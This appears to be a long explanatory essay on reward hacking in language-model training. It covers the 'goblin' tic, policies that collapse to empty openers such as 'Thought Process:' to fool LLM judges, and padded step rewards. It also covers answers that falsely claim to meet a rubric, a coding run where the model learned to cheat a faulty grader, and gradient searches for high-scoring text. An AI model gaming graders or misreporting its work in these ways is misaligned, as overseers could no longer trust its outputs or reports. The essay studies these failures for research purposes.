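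The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and choosing "Nerdy" added instructions to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

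The instructions explain part of the difference, but the word had also grown more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

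If the reward were unrelated to creature words, answers containing them would score higher in about half the datasets. The 76.2% figure doesn't show how large the advantage was or whether the words themselves caused it. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI doesn't report scoring the same answer with and without the goblin. This may not matter much for how the word spread. Reinforcement learning makes all the tokens in a high-scoring response more probable, so a word that tends to appear in the most playful answers can become more common even if it doesn't affect the reward.

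### From Nerdy answers to the rest

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins also became more common in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI describes two ways this could happen.

One is direct transfer during training. The same network writes Nerdy and ordinary answers, so a change to its weights that makes "goblin" more likely under one set of instructions can make it more likely under others. OpenAI tracked the word during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

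That pattern makes sense if training made the model more likely to write the word in general. A language model gives every possible next token a number, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Adding 1.1 to the number for a rare word roughly triples its probability, whatever it was before. If goblins appear 78 times per 10,000 Nerdy answers and once per 10,000 others, tripling both rates gives 234 and three. Nerdy answers still contain two-thirds of all the goblins, so goblins look like a problem with one personality even as they become more common everywhere.

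The other route is the reuse of the model's own outputs:

1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. Training on the reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs.
3. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them.
4. The model becomes more likely to write "goblin", including in outputs that developers may use as later examples.

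By the third step, the habit no longer depends on the reward, because imitation reinforces whatever words the examples contain. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI doesn't say how much each route contributed. It also doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would test whether the reward made goblins more common in ordinary answers.

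Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed up on the goblin case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, which gives some evidence on transfer. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers containing "goblin", under a single system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) each time, then counted goblins under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a rate 62 percentage points lower under the others. Across four behaviors, habits generally spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activations close to their usual state.

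The Nerdy prompt also asked for a playful mentor, so direct transfer may have been weak and the reuse of outputs more important. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, and reinforcement learning may spread habits differently. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader that accepted fake tests. The model learned to cheat under a prompt about programming. It cheated in 50% of answers under that prompt and in 54% under one that explicitly told it not to.

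A habit learned in one stage of training can also affect how far the next one spreads. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and later taught it sycophancy under a particular prompt, the sycophancy spread more widely to other prompts than it did without the goblin training. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts was 7.4 points with the goblin training and 20.7 without it. Such effects make it hard to predict the results of training a chatbot in many stages.

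### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the personality was retired. This drop is weak evidence about what caused the habit, since retiring a setting that produced two-thirds of the mentions would lower the total even if ordinary answers didn't change.

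GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread. It never had a Nerdy personality, but the habit increased again from GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the fixes came too late for it.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". People found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces an April 28 post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He guessed that the model would mention goblins a lot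 without the instruction, since developers usually keep such prompts short.

An instruction like this does not change the model's weights, so the habit can return when someone removes the instruction. OpenAI published a command for Codex users who wanted the creatures back.

Zhao and colleagues tried to confine a habit to the prompt it was trained under by adding a KL penalty during training. The penalty applied only to answers written without a system prompt, and was meant to keep them close to what the model wrote before training. Under prompts other than the training one, the share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 39% to 4.5% in the Qwen model and from 51% to 6% in the Llama model. Both models still mentioned goblins under the training prompt. A similar penalty might have confined mentions of the creatures to the Nerdy personality, although nobody has shown that it would work for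 a model of ChatGPT's size.

### Harmless one at a time

A user who asks about a software bug and reads that a goblin is hiding in the code still gets an answer. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The text is recognizable and usually far from worthless, and apart from the goblin it depends on the prompt. In the wedding-party case one subject took over every story, whereas here a single word appeared in answers about other things.

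A reward that scores one response at a time can't detect this kind of repetition, just as it couldn't penalize the tenth wedding story. People who compare two answers have the same difficulty. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic as a recurring expression that the context only weakly calls for. Because identifying one takes repeated observations, they suggest measuring the share of comparable responses in which it appears. They also suggest having people judge how often it was out of place, since some uses are appropriate, such as a goblin in a fairy tale.

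A small sample can easily miss a tic. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post written when the Codex instruction was attracting attention, describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models. In one test, each model was asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Goblins came up in two of the 50 answers without a system prompt and in none with the Codex prompt. In a word game, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favorite word eight times out of ten, but GPT-5.5 never chose it.

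The post treats these results as evidence against a cause in RLHF and tentatively attributes the habit to a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI's audit supports a cause in RLHF, and the post's tests couldn't have settled the question. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 contained a goblin, a sample of 50 would contain none 95% of the time. Choosing a favorite word is also a different task from writing a metaphor. The website LM Arena, which has far more conversations to search, did find evidence of the habit in its traffic.

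The word "goblin" would also have been hard to predict from OpenAI's aim. In the parts of the Nerdy prompt that it published, OpenAI asked for playfulness, enthusiasm for science and a sense of the world's strangeness, but didn't mention creatures. A careful reviewer might have expected puns or too many references to science fiction. As with the classifications in *Magical Categories*, many verbal habits fit a request for playful writing, and training happened to strengthen this one.

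The result was a nuisance rather than a disaster. It came from training an ordinary product, and there is no sign that anyone optimized the policy against the reward as far as possible, so it is weak evidence of what text would score highest. It is better evidence that developers can unknowingly reward a habit they never asked for, and that a model can keep the habit after the setting in which they rewarded it is gone.

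### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward for the Nerdy personality came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, an LLM judge given a description of the personality, or something else. So it's unclear whether the reward mispredicted people's taste or correctly predicted that they would enjoy a goblin in a single answer. OpenAI also gives no absolute frequencies, so a 175% increase might mean a few goblins in a million answers or a few in a thousand.

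It also doesn't explain why goblins did so well. Comments under *goblin mode 24 hours later* offer some plausible background. "Gremlin" is an old word for a mysterious fault in a machine, especially in aviation, and fantasy creatures are common in programmers' slang. One commenter quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects what the user types. The model's training data probably included plenty of such writing, which would make creatures a natural choice for a nerdy voice. That doesn't explain why the use of "goblin" rose so much faster than that of "gremlin" after GPT-5.1, or why pigeons appeared too.

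### Since April

No published count seems to show whether goblins have disappeared from newer models' answers. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the latest releases. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, it addressed stock terminology and awkward phrasing but gave selected examples rather than rates.

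Users have noticed other tics. When ChatGPT offers emotional support in Chinese, it often uses a phrase that literally means "I will catch you steadily", according to *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, Wilkins's summary of reporting by Wired. Chinese users made a meme of ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall. One suggested cause of the tic is that the people who judge training text prefer familiar phrases. Max Spero, who runs the AI-text detector Pangram, told Wired that developers don't know how to teach a model that good writing stops being good after ten repetitions.

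In August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described ChatGPT using the f-word in casual conversation before the user had. The evidence was one journalist's experience, similar reports from colleagues and two Reddit threads. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a later report by Vals that found models swear mostly when they are stuck, and mostly to themselves. This pattern looks more like a reaction to failure than a style rewarded in training, though the cause remains unclear.

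A different kind of reward may explain why many people find recent models' writing hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine recent models with human writing. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often described lifeless things as doing what normally only living things do, such as a conversation "eating its own tail". Clark and colleagues suspect that training for math and code rewards short, dense text. When they fine-tuned a model with a length penalty, it came to prefer compressed phrasing, even in kinds of sentence that the training hadn't covered. As with the goblins, a preference learned in one setting carried over to others. Difficult phrasing can also be reduced. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered several measures of such phrasing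 in chat, coding and essays.

Some recent tics are much less readable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes small models that learned to write stories with a model's own judgments as the reward and began inserting stray non-English tokens. One otherwise fluent opening introduces a journalist who has spent her career covering small-town oddities, with a string of punctuation marks apparently in place of her newspaper's name.

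## Training runs that ended in near-empty answers

A chatbot that mentions goblins still answers the question, but in a few training runs the policy stopped answering and wrote little more than the opening words of an answer. Most of these policies were being trained on problems with known answers, and their reward was meant to depend on a correct answer.

A program can compare a response with an answer key, but it often rejects a right answer written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that standard checking programs recognized only 86% of correct math answers on average. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, which reads the question, the response and the correct answer, then decides whether the answers match. That task looks much easier than predicting which response people will like.

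### A policy that wrote "Thought Process:"

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy in this way on 30,000 questions. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply.

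The policy had collapsed into writing openers such as "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." When Zhao and colleagues gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, it wrote only "Thought Process:" in response to 94% of them. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

The run included a KL penalty, but at β = 0.01 it was too weak to stop the collapse.

A correct solution would also have earned a reward of 1, so the judge did not score the opener above a good answer. The opener earned more on average because the policy could write it every time, whereas its real attempts were sometimes wrong. If a policy can solve half the questions, real attempts earn 0.5 on average and the opener earns 0.9. The collapse therefore shows that the judge couldn't distinguish empty answers from correct ones, but not that it scored empty answers higher.

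"Thought Process:" is recognizable as human language, but unlike a padded answer, it is useless to the user and doesn't depend on the question. No labeler would accept two words and a colon as the solution to a math problem, so the mistake is clearly the judge's, and in that respect the output resembles the molecular smiley face more than the wired one.

### How often judges accept empty answers

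Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten content-free responses, each paired with questions from five datasets. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were opening words or phrases, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the acceptance rate for "Thought process:" on four datasets, then the average across all ten responses and five datasets.

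| Judge | General questions | School math (GSM8K) | Harder math (MATH) | Competition math (AIME) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
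| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |

A judge that rejects near-empty answers to one kind of question may accept them for another. Claude 4 almost never accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to general questions, but it did so on about a third of the competition problems. GPT-4o almost never accepted the phrase on those problems. On the MATH dataset, Claude 4 accepted a single blank space 57.7% of the time.

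The same judges did well on ordinary responses. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Its errors on empty answers are another case of a standard that works on familiar text failing on unfamiliar text.

Small changes of wording also mattered. On school math, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 37% of the time and "The solution" only 8%.

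### Why larger judges did worse

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. The smallest, at 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but it also barely agreed with people about ordinary answers. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and compare its solution, rather than the policy's response, with the answer key. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school math and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

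The prompt may also explain the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger general-purpose judges were mostly harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their empty or manipulative answers to math problems, on average across 13 kinds. But their prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question, and larger judges may be easier to fool only when they have a problem to solve.

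Asking a judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably fix the problem. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the weakness with extra training data. They started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence, and labeled it incorrect. One such sentence is only a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, the median and the average.

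After fine-tuning on all 180,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and a 32-billion-parameter one accepted 0.8%, although none of the ten test responses had appeared in the added data. The smaller judge agreed with people about ordinary responses almost exactly as often as a judge trained without the additions.

The truncated answers account for only part of this result. A judge of the same size trained on the original 160,000 examples alone accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before any such training, though that model had a different prompt. Adding the truncated answers helped most on NaturalReasoning, where it cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%.

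The repair also covers only one kind of empty answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, might fool a judge too. They tested the repaired judges on a fixed list of responses, but a policy in training can produce responses outside that list.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test. They then trained a policy with a checking program and used the judge only for answers that the program rejected. After about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a lone "{" or long runs of meaningless text. In an otherwise similar run with the original judge, the policy did not exploit it.

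A judge that gave its verdict without written reasoning was more reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy kept improving.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge that accepts empty answers does no harm if the policy never writes one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether how often the policy writes an answer helps explain which flaw it exploits. They multiplied how often the starting policy writes a given kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. With 256 responses per training step, an answer that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3, so training should reinforce it sooner.

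Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 kinds they studied, and the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps of ordinary training, so they fine-tuned it on some empty answers beforehand. With this preparation, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs, each time starting with the answer that had the highest exposure. The answer the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs.

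All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted response gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems, the judges at first accepted about 20% of responses, which gives a weight of about 1.9. On easy ones they accepted about 64%, which gives a weight of 0.7. An accepted empty answer therefore gets much more weight when the policy can't solve the problem.

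Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with one kind of empty answer automatically rejected, and in all four the policy exploited another kind. In the two runs where they blocked the kind that the policy had originally exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

They also tested two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but accepted "{" on 84.7%, a flaw that a test with "Thought process:" alone would have missed. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost never accepted the other empty answers, so at least one recent judge resists all the known ones. The prompts for both judges left out the question, which probably made the judges harder to fool.

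### Rewards for individual steps

Training that scored each step of a solution had already produced nonsense in 2024. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems. The policy received a reward for a correct final answer, plus the sum of the scores a second model gave its steps.

The policy learned to write many short, useless steps, and it solved fewer problems than a policy rewarded only for correct answers. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern.", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers.", which scored 0.97. Later steps were an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and the total was 146.

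The scoring model gave the step "nothing" a low score, 0.13, but any positive score raises the total. If the two rewards have equal weight, eight such steps add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. Gao and colleagues confirmed that adding nonsense steps to a correct solution raised its total.

Adding up step scores means the policy always gains reward by writing another easy step, which is a text equivalent of filling the galaxy with smiley faces. But much of the fault here lies in adding up the scores. Gao and colleagues stabilized training with two alternatives that kept the same scoring model. One penalizes bad steps and never gives a positive reward. The other rewards differences between the scores of neighboring steps, so the total can't keep growing with the number of steps.

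*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports related failures with a scoring model trained on human labels. When the scores for each step were summed, the policy learned to describe how it would approach a problem but never solve it, because planning steps scored well and attempts at a solution often didn't. Other responses shrank to one step or none, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Scoring a solution by its worst step greatly reduced the exploitation, and checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced it further.

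Reward models that score individual steps remain easy to exploit. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy quickly exploited a reward model trained on correct labels, while exploitation was rarer and milder with one trained without labels. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, cites a run in which rewording the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward.

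### Answers that praise themselves

An answer can also be long and nearly empty. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with a rubric that listed the points a good answer should cover. An LLM judge decided which points each response had covered. One policy learned to write that it had covered them.

For example, one question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy wrote that the derivation was complete, that each section was clearly labeled and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." It also claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, which would be more than the judge could process. The judge gave it full marks, but gave only 0.648 to another policy's answer that contained formulas. Unlike the judge that accepted "Thought Process:", this one scored an empty answer above a substantive one.

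After 600 training steps, 75% of the first policy's responses contained phrases of this kind. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade those responses, with instructions to give no credit for mere claims and to quote the text that supported each point. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently detect much of the emptiness, but its original instructions had not prompted it to check. The remaining score suggests that many responses had some content.

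In another run, the policy wrote instructions for answering questions instead of answering them. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed things to discuss and examples to provide but explained nothing, and the response again received full marks. By step 896, 43% of responses looked like such outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

These responses are recognizable and often close to worthless, but they are less uniform than "Thought Process:". The statistical physics answer mentions the partition function, and the one about drives mentions wear. The judge had a separate rubric for each question, so a policy could be rewarded for naming the right topics even when it explained none of them.

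*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which other researchers also saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool a grader. Those researchers added rubric items against it.

The self-praise may have begun before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had first trained the policy to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score without mentioning the rubric. They suspect that some of those answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning then favored the claims. When they instead had the larger model guide the policy's own responses token by token, only 1.7% of responses contained such phrases after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and regrading barely changed the score.

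## The highest-scoring words, found by direct search

A policy in training can only exploit responses it happens to write, so even a collapse into "Thought Process:" doesn't show which response the judge would have scored highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched ten public reward models directly, without using a policy. Nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four of the ten started as Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, and six as versions of Meta's Llama 3.

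### Every possible one-token answer

Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, including English words, word fragments, foreign words, emoji, pieces of code and stretches of blank space.

The search tried every token, so the winner is the true optimum among one-token answers. The search also had no reference model or KL penalty to keep it near human text, so a stray piece of code would have won if it had scored highest. By contrast, when Christian and colleagues looked at which tokens fine-tuned language models were most likely to write first, many of the top tokens were common openers such as "The" and "A".

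"LOVE" or "Love" came first for eight of the ten reward models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" came first for the other two. These are reasonable answers, and they scored far above the rest of the vocabulary. In the smallest Gemma-based reward model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, about seven standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest-scoring token was only about three below the average.

The top words only narrowly beat their nearest rivals, though. In the same reward model, "felicity" scored 4.47, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 48% chance of beating "LOVE". The 3-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model that ranked "freedom" first scored it 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. Changing "LOVE" to lowercase lowered its score by 0.97, far more than the 0.11 between "freedom" and "LOVE", although few people would care that much about capital letters.

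Some of the other high scorers are odd. The small Gemma-based reward model ranked "sonder" above "Wonder". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. One of the Llama-based reward models, with 8 billion parameters, ranked the end-of-text marker second. That marker amounts to a blank answer, so a worthless answer came close to winning even in this small space. The same model ranked ".Nullable", a programming term, sixth, just ahead of "love".

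The lowest-scoring tokens differed more between reward models. The small Gemma-based reward model gave its lowest scores to words for rape and murder, to "Hitler" and to slurs and profanity. The reward model that preferred "freedom" gave most of its lowest scores to code such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the first model and training for helpfulness on the second. The lowest-scoring tokens of one large Gemma-based reward model also included "airlines" and "semesters", which neither explanation covers.

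### The same words for the worst thing ever

Christian and colleagues also asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words now scored higher than positive ones, so the scores did depend on the question. But some words scored well on both the "best" and the "worst" question. Among tokens that appear in both vocabularies, the one with the highest combined score was evasive for nine of the ten reward models, such as "subjective", "Impossible", "Depends" or "opinion". An evasive answer is partly independent of the prompt, like the reply that praises the question and offers to help. It isn't always an exploit, since the greatest thing ever is a matter of opinion, but a policy could use it to get a good score without answering the question.

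Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten reward models on the "best" question, eight on the "greatest" question and seven on the "worst" question. This is partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues corrected for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in only two reward models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the underlying language models, which learned to predict common words. If so, the reward adds to the KL penalty's existing pull toward common wording.

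### Why one preferred love and another freedom

The same developer trained the reward models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first, using the same comparisons. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference to the language models they were built on. It tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the Gemma-based reward models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included on average five words about relationships, such as "Love" and "Compassion", and none about individual achievement or independence. For the Llama-based ones, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3 respectively. Before any training on preferences, the Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

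Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether comparisons could remove the difference. The gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. About 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap, but a reward model based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after the same number.

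Neither preference is clearly a mistake. Labelers compare answers to users' requests, and few of those comparisons would show whether people value love above freedom, so inductive bias had to determine the preference, as in Yudkowsky's counting argument. Much of that bias came from pretraining, and it was enough to change which answer scored highest.

### Sports bras and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*

Because the one-token test has no human answers to compare with, Christian and colleagues also used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among 7,530 items. The researchers changed the question to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had the reward models score every item as an answer.

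People ranked "Universe" first, followed by "Water", "Information", "Knowledge" and "Love". Five of the reward models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", which people had ranked 59th. "Compassion" and "Imagination" each got the highest score from one model, and people had ranked both in the top 75. But another model gave its highest score to "Sports bra", which people had ranked 2,167th, and another to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book by Douglas Hofstadter, which people had ranked 3,997th.

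Both of these reward models had scored "LOVE" highest in the one-token test, and the one that scored "Sports bra" highest here had ranked the end-of-text marker second. The search covered the whole list, so these odd answers are the highest-scoring items on it. The list was far shorter than the vocabulary, which shows that a strange answer can score highest without an enormous search. "Sports bra" is a poor answer but not gibberish, since it names a real and useful thing.

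The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the chance that two rankings put a random pair of items in the same order minus the chance that they put it in opposite orders. The average between the reward models and people was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means the same order for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The average between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs, so the reward models had a good deal in common that people on the site did not share.

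This is weaker evidence of error than it seems. EloEverything's users are volunteers who may not be representative, they saw pictures, and they were asked "Which do you rank higher?" rather than which is the greatest. A few items had only six comparisons. It would also be hard to argue that "Universe" is right and "Unconditional love" is wrong. The disagreement at the bottom of the list is harder to excuse, because people ranked the Holocaust last and most of the reward models placed it substantially higher.

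### Low scores for words about groups of people

EloEverything's users ranked the item "Black people" about 203rd, while its average rank among the reward models was 6,591st. In the one-token test, the reward model that preferred "freedom" gave a word for gay people its second-lowest score, below almost every piece of code.

The same words did not score well as answers to the "worst" question, as they should have if the reward models had learned that these groups were bad. In the small Gemma-based reward model, ordinary words for Jewish, African and Asian people had some of the lowest combined scores on the two questions. That model seems to have learned to penalize the words themselves. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in answers that labelers rejected as harmful, so the reward model came to treat them as a sign of harm. Hate speech classifiers make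 a similar mistake. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the reward models' training data, which developers often document poorly.

Other work has found related biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that adding instructions to the prompt doesn't fully correct this. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a reward model that scored identical responses about 0.24 higher when the demographic attribute in the prompt was white or male. That constant advantage cancels out in GRPO, because every response to the same prompt receives it. A penalty on a word in the response does affect training, because some responses may contain the word while others don't. A policy could raise its score by never mentioning some groups, even when a user asks about them.

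### Longer answers from a row of x's

Trying every answer quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. With Gemma's vocabulary, there are about 66 billion two-token answers and 10¹⁰⁸ with 20 tokens. Christian and colleagues therefore searched for longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that other researchers had developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It works as follows:

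1. Start with any text, such as a row of x's.
2. Use the reward model's gradient to estimate, for each position, which replacement tokens would raise the score most.
3. Try a number of these replacements and score the resulting texts.
4. Keep the best one and repeat.

The search never adds or removes a token, so the text keeps its starting length. Nothing in the search favors grammatical or probable text. The same method can look for the lowest score.

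Christian and colleagues ran the search on the small Gemma-based reward model. When they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and started from three hyphens, the search found "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side, which is how many chatbots mark bold text. This scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into a 99% chance that a person would prefer the version with asterisks. People don't prefer bold text that strongly, so this is a clear but harmless exploit. A similar answer with "LIFE" scored 9.45.

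For longer answers, the prompt dropped the request for one word and was just "What is the best thing ever?" A search that started from a row of x's reached 9.68, the highest reported score. Its text begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued:", continues with "authentic Love" between asterisks, and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A second search started from three sensible sentences about how the best thing is subjective. The resulting text kept that point but ended with "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss", and scored 9.34.

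The two results read like badly translated greeting cards. A chatbot's reference model would almost never write them, but a person can recognize the words and most of the sentiment. They also share several habits with trained policies, including bold text, exclamation marks and warmth toward the user. The search's answer for the worst thing ever, again starting from a row of x's, resembles the self-praising responses that fooled an LLM judge. This answer, which scored 7.52, opens with "PHD HERE", describes the matter as "Never measurable", and ends with "This famous response WINS!"

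The lowest-scoring texts, by contrast, are mostly names from programming, such as "invokingState", mixed with runs of symbols, with scores as low as −16.97. One search for a low score started from a list of words the reward model scored highly, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", and still ended in code. This reward model had learned to give low scores to at least some kinds of gibberish.

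### How close these texts are to the optimum

A gradient search can't show that the longer texts are near-optimal, as the follow-up claims. It stops when it finds no single replacement that helps, even though changing many tokens at once might. Different starting texts led to different results, so at least one result was not the optimum. The much longer answer about "authentic Love" also scored barely higher than the three-token answer with "LIFE". The questions weren't identical, but a thorough search would probably have gained more from the extra tokens.

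The one-token results don't have this problem, but they cover very little text. Suppose one answer in a billion gets a wildly inflated score. A search through 256,000 single tokens would probably find none of these answers, while the set of two-token answers would contain about 66. So even if the highest-scoring single tokens are sensible, that is only weak evidence that the highest-scoring longer answers would be too.

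The question also limits the evidence. No answer to "What is the best thing ever?" is of much practical use, so it is hard to say whether the greeting-card text is worthless or just badly written. The same search on the question about red wine and a cotton shirt would have shown whether the highest-scoring text still contained usable advice. Christian and colleagues also don't report how the small reward model scored a fluent, thoughtful answer of similar length, so their results don't establish that it ranked broken English above good writing.

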